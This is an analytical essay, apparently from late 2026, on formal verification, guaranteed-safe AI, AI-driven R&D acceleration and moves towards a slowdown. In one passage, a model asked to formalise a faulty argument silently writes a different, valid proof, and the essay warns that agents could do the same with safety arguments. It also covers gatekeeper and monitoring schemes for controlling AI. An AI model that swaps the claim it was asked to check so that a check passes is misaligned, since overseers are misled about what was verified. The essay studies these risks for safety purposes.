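Bursuc and colleagues reported that the score on DafnyBench had risen to 96%, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that this figure includes every task that at least one of the models solved. Dafny and Verus are languages for verified programming that pass much of the proof to automatic solvers, while Lean needs the proof written out, which probably explains part of the difference between their scores. These scores are more than a year old. EasyProver has since settled all 189 tasks in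 VERINA, a Lean benchmark, though proving a statement false also counts as settling the task.

EasyProver uses Claude Fable 5 with no extra training, and its hardest proofs took more than 300 sub-agents. Ganguly and colleagues built a new test, AEGIS, because the older ones had become too easy. One agent solves a programming puzzle in the language Rust, a tool translates the solution into Lean, and another agent writes statements about it for EasyProver to prove. Real code has complications that textbook mathematics lacks, such as numbers too large for the space allotted to them. The pipeline also deliberately generates some false statements, so even a perfect prover might not score 100%. The programs in AEGIS are still small, self-contained functions.

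Some work deals with larger software. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents produced 92 faster rewrites of functions from 17 software repositories, each with a proof that it was equivalent to the original. But the proofs compare the rewrites with Lean translations of the original code, so if a translation is wrong, a rewrite could pass the proof and still behave differently from the code it replaces.

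Most of the newest scores come from the people who built the systems. This matters less than it would for most benchmarks, because anyone with the files can run the checker again. The DafnyBench re-test is more independent, since Bursuc and colleagues tested other organisations' models, but one of the researchers, Max Tegmark, is a leading advocate of provably safe AI.

### New mathematics, with and without Lean

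On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family corresponds to one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of them.

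Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 manuscripts with Lean proofs. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of main results had a Lean proof. The two figures are roughly consistent if each of the 372 families has one main result, since 42% of 372 is about 156.

A developer that publishes only its successes usually weakens its evidence, but a valid Lean proof is just as valid after thousands of failures. The failures still matter for judging the model's reliability. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve.

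The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the majority, which have not been checked in Lean.

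Outsiders have checked only parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, as reported in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Mathematicians have to read the rest in the usual way, which could take years for a collection this size.

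Readers of a Lean proof still need to know exactly what it proves. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Its model took 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

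In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that they contain different arguments. For example, one estimate needs four extra derivatives of a function in the paper but five in the Lean version. Bastounis et al. accept that the Lean code supports the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

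Bastounis and colleagues also give a simple example of how this happens. They asked GPT-6 Astra to put into Lean a faulty argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. Astra wrote a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's acceptance of the proof did not confirm the original argument.

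The same thing could happen in bootstrapping if agents translated safety arguments into Lean. A safety assessment consists mostly of informal reasoning, and an agent could replace a bad argument with a valid proof of something slightly different. Bastounis and colleagues prove that the general problem of translating faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so people may still be able to check the translations that matter.

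### Guaranteed-safe AI

In 2023, Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that proofs of safety are the only reliable way to control AI much more capable than people. The following year, David Dalrymple and a large group of co-authors developed a framework for what they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
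- A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

Suppose an AI balances supply and demand on a power grid. The world model would cover the power stations, the lines and the range of likely demand. With an invented limit, the specification might be:

P(blackout | AI's plan) ≤ P(blackout | AI does nothing) + 0.000001

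A "gatekeeper" would let the AI carry out a plan only if the verifier accepted a proof that the plan satisfies this.

Even a flawless proof leaves doubt about the world model and the specification. Let p be the probability that both are adequate, and s the probability that the system is safe even if they aren't. With a valid proof:

P(safe) = p + (1 − p) × s

Suppose a correct proof shows that a system meets its specification. If there is an 80% chance that the specification guarantees safety, and a 30% chance that the system is safe even if the specification doesn't guarantee it, then the probability that the system is safe is 86%. A better theorem prover can't raise that probability, but a better specification can.

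The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, in mid-2024 to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple led it at first. The programme runs to the end of 2027 and has changed a great deal since it began.

In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for AI agents that build formal models and proofs. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and shifted the Safeguarded AI programme's focus to cybersecurity.

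The programme has also changed its political aims. It was originally meant to help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that progress in AI had disproved the assumption that dangerous systems might not become openly available. By mid-2026, ARIA had fully funded the tools and was looking for teams to verify security-critical software and for others to attack it.

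ARIA could therefore meet its new goals without showing that anyone can prove a powerful AI safe. Its change of course makes the proof-based plan less likely to succeed, mainly for political reasons. But the technical reason for the change was that AI had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, which should make proofs easier to find.

### Objections to the plan

A proof covers only what is in the world model. A proof of safety would not have saved NASA's Mars Observer, for example, if the engineers' model had left out oxidiser vapour leaking past a valve. To address this limitation, Ammann proposes representing uncertainty explicitly and monitoring the system while it runs. If observations stop matching the model, a simpler backup controller can take over. That seems reasonable for a power grid, which has fairly clear safe states. A suitable backup is much harder to identify for an AI that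 advises a government or designs its own successor.

Human values are even harder to specify. Like the program that added up absolute values, a superintelligence might satisfy a faulty specification to the letter in a useless or dangerous way. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can reply that a developer doesn't have to specify everything people care about. The developer can give an AI a narrow task, such as running the power grid, and prove only that certain harms stay unlikely. This makes the problem more manageable, but the AI would lack the general-purpose abilities that companies most want to sell.

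Ammann accepts that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and research on how groups with different preferences could agree on an acceptable level of risk. These problems are worth working on, but Ammann presents them as unsolved.

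The last objection is that a large neural network has billions of parameters and no tidy structure for a proof to follow. Ammann concedes that it may not be feasible to find a conventional proof that a network keeps a power grid stable.

She considers certificates a promising alternative. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which is like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. If the function's value falls at every step until the system reaches a safe state, the system must settle there. Finding such a function is hard, but an AI can do it, and a much simpler program can check the result. The check still has to cover every state the system might reach, and those states are far easier to define for a grid than for an AI that talks to people.

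Tegmark and Omohundro suggested extracting what a network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code and verifying that code instead of the network. With current interpretability tools, researchers can't fully explain even a single activation in a large language model, let alone replace the whole network with readable code.

The proof-based plan may also require people to trust AI. A kernel can check the proofs an AI finds, so people don't need to trust the AI for that. But they would probably want its help with the world model and the specification as well, and no kernel can check those. Ammann says that how much ARIA can get from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". If AI systems did much of this work, the plan would have some of the same problems that bootstrapping has with research that nobody can score.

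### Why progress helps both plans

Dalrymple wants ARIA's tools to help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects by themselves, as bootstrapping requires. Formal proofs would suit Carlsmith's preference for automating checkable research first. They would also make better training rewards than ordinary tests, because a program would earn the reward only if it were correct in every case, which is much harder to fake. Verified software could also help developers contain their research agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, and its appeal is clear after the attack on Hugging Face.

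None of this helps much with the research that worries Bowkis and colleagues most. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether an honesty test measures honesty. So the recent progress should raise confidence in bootstrapping only slightly. For example, if the progress was 90% likely assuming bootstrapping would work and 85% likely assuming it wouldn't, a reader who gave bootstrapping a 27% chance of working should move to 28%.

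The proof-based plan needs these tools more, but it has always faced other obstacles too. Suppose a reader gives the plan a 10% chance of working. If the progress in theorem proving were 95% likely if the plan would work and 80% likely if it would fail, that progress would raise the estimate to about 12%. If ARIA's retreat from gatekeepers were 40% likely in the first case and 60% likely in the second, it would then lower the estimate to about 8%.

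Readers can tell the two plans apart by what people manage to prove. So far, nearly all the successes are in mathematics or ordinary code. The table shows how much some further results should change confidence if they arrived by the end of 2027, again using invented likelihood ratios.

| Result | Bootstrapping, from 28% | Proof-based plan, from 8% |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems verify a large piece of ordinary software, such as an operating system | 29% | 9% |
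| Agents put real safety arguments into Lean, and specialists confirm that the formal versions mean the same thing | 38% | 9% |
| People with AI help find nearly all the flaws that others planted in specifications of physical systems | 35% | 18% |
| Researchers prove that a large neural network will keep a real physical system within safe limits, and outsiders can't find a serious fault in the assumptions | 30% | 34% |

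The result in the last row would raise confidence in the proof-based plan the most because it would address the objections about the physical world and about neural networks together. The 34% comes from giving such a proof a probability of 0.30 if the plan would work and 0.05 if it would fail. If nobody produces one by the end of 2027, confidence in the plan falls from 8% to 6% under the same assumptions. The drop is small, but it would be hard to attribute the lack of a proof to weak theorem provers, since they already solve nearly everything in PutnamBench.

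## How fast AI is speeding up its own development

The same progress that makes AI better at writing proofs also makes it better at building stronger AI. If that brings the next generation sooner, people have less time to align and check it. Some people use "recursive self-improvement" only for the full form of this process, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. Others use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, as METR (2026) points out. It is therefore more useful to ask how strong the feedback is than whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

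In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks extra time would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating, but that researchers can learn a lot from today's models.

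### A model of the gap between generations

Suppose a developer without AI help would produce a new generation every T months. Let s_c be the factor by which AI speeds up capability work, and s_a the factor by which it speeds up alignment work. The next generation then arrives after T ÷ s_c months, which gives:

alignment work per generation = T × s_a ÷ s_c (in months of work at the old pace)

time for human review = T ÷ s_c (in calendar months)

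If the next model would take 6 months to build without AI (T = 6), and AI makes capabilities work 2 times as fast (s_c = 2) and alignment work 3 times as fast (s_a = 3), the model arrives after 3 months. By then the developer has done 9 months' worth of alignment work, compared with 6 without AI, but people have had only 3 months to review it. If s_a is 1.5 instead, the developer has done only 4.5 months' worth. Alignment work keeps up with capabilities only if s_a is at least as large as s_c.

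Even then, review can hold everything up. Suppose reviewers could only just keep up at the old pace, and let s_r be the factor by which AI speeds up reliable review. Then:

checked alignment work per generation = T × (the smaller of s_a and s_r) ÷ s_c

If s_a is 3 but review is no faster, the developer gets 3 months' worth of checked work, and adding research agents won't increase it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review similarly became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole.

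The model assumes that every generation needs the same amount of alignment work, that AI research is as good as human research, and that agents can divide the work freely. All three assumptions are probably too optimistic. For example, stronger AI models may need more work, and a four-month test can't finish in a three-month gap between AI models, however many agents are available. The model also keeps the speed-ups constant and assumes that the developer builds the next AI model as soon as it can, but a developer could wait, as proposals for minimum periods between AI models would require.

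### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks, which measure what models can do, can't show how much those models speed up AI development. Evidence of that speedup has to come from inside AI companies.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise.

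Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and about 26% in August. By August, it led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it entirely alone.

This is a steep rise, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% used to take up 26% of everyone's time and now takes none, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole process would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because supervision takes time. Claude models also made the ratings, so raters other than Claude models should repeat them.

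Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies researchers more than doubled their output. He assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which may be wrong, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

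OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, though they also had more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects the pace of overall progress to rise less than these figures.

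### An outside check on Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR thinks Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes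 the assessment.

| Estimate for Anthropic | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's benchmark index and unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
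| Staff using the strongest internal model, on their own productivity | About 12 times |

The last figure comes from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress is now twice as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. That is close enough to two that METR's estimate doesn't clearly contradict what Anthropic said in September. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating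 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. The tasks in Anthropic's index are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. And METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a large part in the faster progress of late 2025. One may be the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of the four capability measures it studied and attributed it to these models.

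Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His reason for secrecy is fair, but because of the redactions, the best available estimate of s_c depends on trusting a few researchers.

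In the model, a six-month gap shrinks to 3 months if METR's central estimate is right, 4.6 months if the true acceleration is 1.3x, and 2 months if it is 3x. Whether AI caused the acceleration doesn't affect the time available now, but it matters for predicting later gaps, because an acceleration caused by AI may grow as AI improves.

### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this would happen. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their basic model, better algorithms lead to more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if:

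a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in algorithms changes the amount of new improvement found, apart from any help from better AI. In traditional industries a is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. In the feedback loop through AI, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI c% more capable, and a 1% rise in AI capability increases the amount of new improvement found by b%.

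Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.4. The total is 0.82, so progress would gradually slow down if outside inputs stopped growing. If AI became more useful to researchers and b rose to 1.5, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up by itself. The speed-up might not last, because a shortage of data, computing power or human judgement could lower b or c.

Cunningham and colleagues then used real data to make an estimate, which they call tentative. They calculate that the acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, though that figure has been rising. Because 9% is fairly close to 15%, their estimate doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

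METR's finding does not show that Anthropic has passed this point, because AI could double the speed of progress without causing any further acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction using a number like the reproduction number in epidemiology. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. Rapid progress can happen while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, so steady benchmark trends don't prove that a developer still has plenty of time.

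A self-sustaining acceleration would be much worse for bootstrapping than a single doubling. If the first gap between generations were 3 months and each later gap were half as long as the one before, the next two would last 6 weeks and 3 weeks, and the total would never exceed 6 months, however many generations followed.

According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people. But METR saw signs that AI's autonomous work will soon matter more, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times during the assessment.

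### How fast alignment work is going

All these measurements are about capabilities or AI development as a whole. Nobody appears to have published a separate estimate of s_a for a company's alignment work, although bootstrapping depends on it just as much.

The indirect evidence conflicts. Agents' success at reducing ten known failures suggests s_a could be high on problems researchers can already score. Their two rejected papers suggest it is much lower for open-ended questions. GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on tasks labelled as safety research suggests s_a could fall behind s_c even when the tasks are equally hard. Anthropic publishes how it divides its computing power between AI development and safety research, but this is a poor measure of how much safety research gets done, because safety research usually needs less computing power.

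A developer could measure s_a by randomly assigning alignment projects to teams with its newest agents or teams with only last year's, and recording how long each team took to produce a result that independent experts accepted. Running the same experiment on capability projects would give a comparable figure for s_c. The measured time should include the experts' checking, because agents don't solve the problem if they write papers quickly but the papers take months to check. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, and companies could report that share separately for alignment.

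Independent checks are also scarce. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI reported its own figures. A second group with access to Anthropic's unredacted evidence could check METR's interpretation without publishing the redacted parts.

### How far the speed should move a reader

Suppose an acceleration like the one METR found had a probability of 0.55 if bootstrapping would work and 0.70 if it would fail. The reader who gave bootstrapping a 28% chance of working after the progress in formal proof should then lower that to about 23%. The acceleration also gives diplomats less time, so a halt becomes less likely to succeed. Its chances probably fall by less, though, because a halt that takes effect stops the gaps from shrinking further.

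Now that progress has doubled this year, a reader who already expected this should not lower their confidence in AI-bootstrapped alignment again. Many people did not expect it. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi.

The results in the table would justify a further change. The percentages start from 23% and use invented likelihood ratios.

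| Measurement | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison of alignment and capability projects, with the time for review included | AI speeds up alignment at least as much: rise to 43% | AI speeds up capabilities at least twice as much: fall to 13% |
| METR's assessment, repeated at several developers a year later | Progress is under 1.3 times the 2024–2025 pace: rise to 31% | It is over 4 times that pace: fall to 11% |
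| Gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Stays under 10%: rise to 28% | Stays above 15% for a year: fall to 15% |

The randomised comparison would be the most useful because a high s_c is survivable if alignment work and its review speed up just as much. A further rise in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index should change confidence very little, since supporters and critics of bootstrapping both expect one. A separate index from Anthropic for alignment research would be more informative. For example, if Claude led 60% of capability work but only 20% of alignment work, that would be an early warning that s_a was falling behind.

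## Political and company moves towards a slowdown or pause

If AI is shortening the time between model generations, companies and governments could deliberately lengthen it. A slowdown would do this, while a pause would stop the training of stronger models. By the end of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they wanted some kind of slowdown, and several members of the US Congress wanted to ban superintelligence. More time between models helps bootstrapping, but the alternatives to it need a pause that could last for decades.

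### Grading a political signal

A political signal is better evidence if the sender sacrificed something to send it and would find it hard to take back. The table assumes a reader who initially gives a halt a 20% chance of working, meaning that governments would agree to one, keep to it and use the time well. It applies invented likelihood ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 3 and 10.

| Signal | What happens if somebody goes back on it | Confidence in a halt, from 20% |
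|---|---|---|
| Statement, open letter or voluntary pledge | Some embarrassment | 22% |
| Costly act by one company | Nothing, though the company can't recover the time or money it has already given up | 25% |
| Binding national law that limits training | Fines or court orders, in one country | 43% |
| Verified international agreement to limit training | Inspectors notice, and other countries respond | 71% |

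A signal's place on this scale matters more than how many people support it. Suppose a letter against superintelligence had a 95% chance of attracting 30,000 signatures if a halt would work and an 85% chance if it wouldn't. The likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1. A letter with 100,000 signatures wouldn't be much stronger evidence, because most of the extra signatories were probably worried already, and none of them has to give anything up. A law that made a company cancel a training run would be much stronger evidence, even if only a few hundred legislators voted for it.

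### Letters, essays and pledges

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training of systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

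The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Over 100,000 people signed it, but the leading companies carried on.

In 2026, the people running those companies began making similar arguments. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoes that of *Pacing the Frontier*, a public appeal from July. Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and the United States to seek an understanding with China. Altman said he agreed about pacing the frontier.

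On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* set out a proposal by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor the model.

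OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next token)

If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, provided that everybody uses the same test text and adjusts for differences in how models divide it into tokens. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at acting on its own without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that matter most. OpenAI would use other tests alongside it. The proposal gives no numbers for its thresholds, so nobody can yet tell whether it would have stopped any model.

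The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, has more powerful signatories than any of the letters, but it is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could make a company more careful but don't oblige it to slow down.

Critics question the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that an earlier appeal from Anthropic, in June, came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown might benefit the leading company, which is a good reason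 to treat the essays as weak evidence of what Anthropic will do, though it doesn't show that their proposals are bad.

### What companies have given up

The companies have also delayed their own work. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

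All three pauses followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies, but Anthropic's next move did not. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to his September essay, that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

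Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it gave up almost half. He also said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of its lead by doing so.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pre-training starts. But it also found that Anthropic had told investors in October, in its share sale documents, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Its cost to Anthropic is less clear. Anthropic's shares rose on the day the essay came out, but index funds had to buy them that day. Anthropic had also released two new models, Claude Fable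 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

The delay is also surprising because in February Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, a change that Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* discussed at the time. Anyone judging only by pledges would have thought Anthropic less likely to slow down, and would have been wrong about November. But nothing now commits Anthropic to do the same again, especially if a competitor is about to overtake it.

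Competitors have not all slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same period. These releases show that one company's delay has only a small effect on how fast the strongest AI improves. Google and OpenAI may not have ignored Anthropic's example, though, because companies finish most of a model's training before they release it.

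### How much time a waiting period would buy

Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier-advancing model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that he compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

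The earlier model of the gap between generations gives a rough idea of the effect. If T is the gap without AI help, s_c is how much AI speeds up capability work, and no work on the next model starts until the wait is over:

gap between generations = wait + T ÷ s_c

At METR's central estimate, a six-month gap has shrunk to three months. A 14-day wait would extend it to about three and a half months, and a 60-day wait to about five. A 90-day wait would bring it back to about six, cancelling out the whole acceleration.

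A 90-day wait would help even more if the acceleration became self-sustaining. In the earlier example, three generations with gaps of 3 months, 6 weeks and 3 weeks took little more than 5 months. Adding a 90-day wait to each gap would bring the total to over 14 months, and no later gap could be shorter than 90 days. Adding a 14-day wait would bring it to less than 7 months, so Anthropic's present rule is mostly useful as a trial of the longer wait.

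These figures are upper limits, because developers could continue capability research with older models while they waited. They would also have a motive to label capability work as safety research. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and Leike observed in 2022 that the two kinds of research look much alike. But if companies applied the exemption honestly, it would be ideal for bootstrapping, since each new model would spend its first weeks working on alignment rather than on its successor's capabilities.

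### Law and public opinion in the United States

Amodei's proposed law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to meet safety standards before training or deploying more capable models. The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The law would be far stronger than the accord, but it is only a proposal. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says it has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

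Some members of Congress want to go further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A bill like this counts as a statement until it passes.

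*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as saying in November that the US opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, although he also said that people had to watch it carefully. A law that slows AI development is therefore unlikely during his presidency unless he changes his mind or many Republicans vote to override him.

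Even without a hostile president, legislation is slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and California didn't pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. If AI progress has doubled in speed, the next such law might come several model generations too late. A serious incident could speed things up, but supporters of a halt would be relying on an accident bad enough to frighten governments but still recoverable.

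Public opinion may help bring about a slowdown or pause. One commentator told Stanton that voters in the November midterms had shown they were "unhappy about AI". That could mean they were worried about jobs, data centres or extinction, and only extinction is a reason to ban superintelligence.

Polls can separate these concerns, but the results depend heavily on the question. Most people would probably say yes to "Should AI companies slow down to make sure their products are safe?" because it mentions a benefit and no cost. "Should the United States stop training stronger AI even if China continues?" is closer to the choice politicians think they face. A majority yes to the second question would be much better evidence of political will, particularly if people also said the issue would change their vote.

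### Talks between the United States and China

In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Both governments described the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and promised another exchange by or in November. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials kept export controls on chips out of the preparatory talks.

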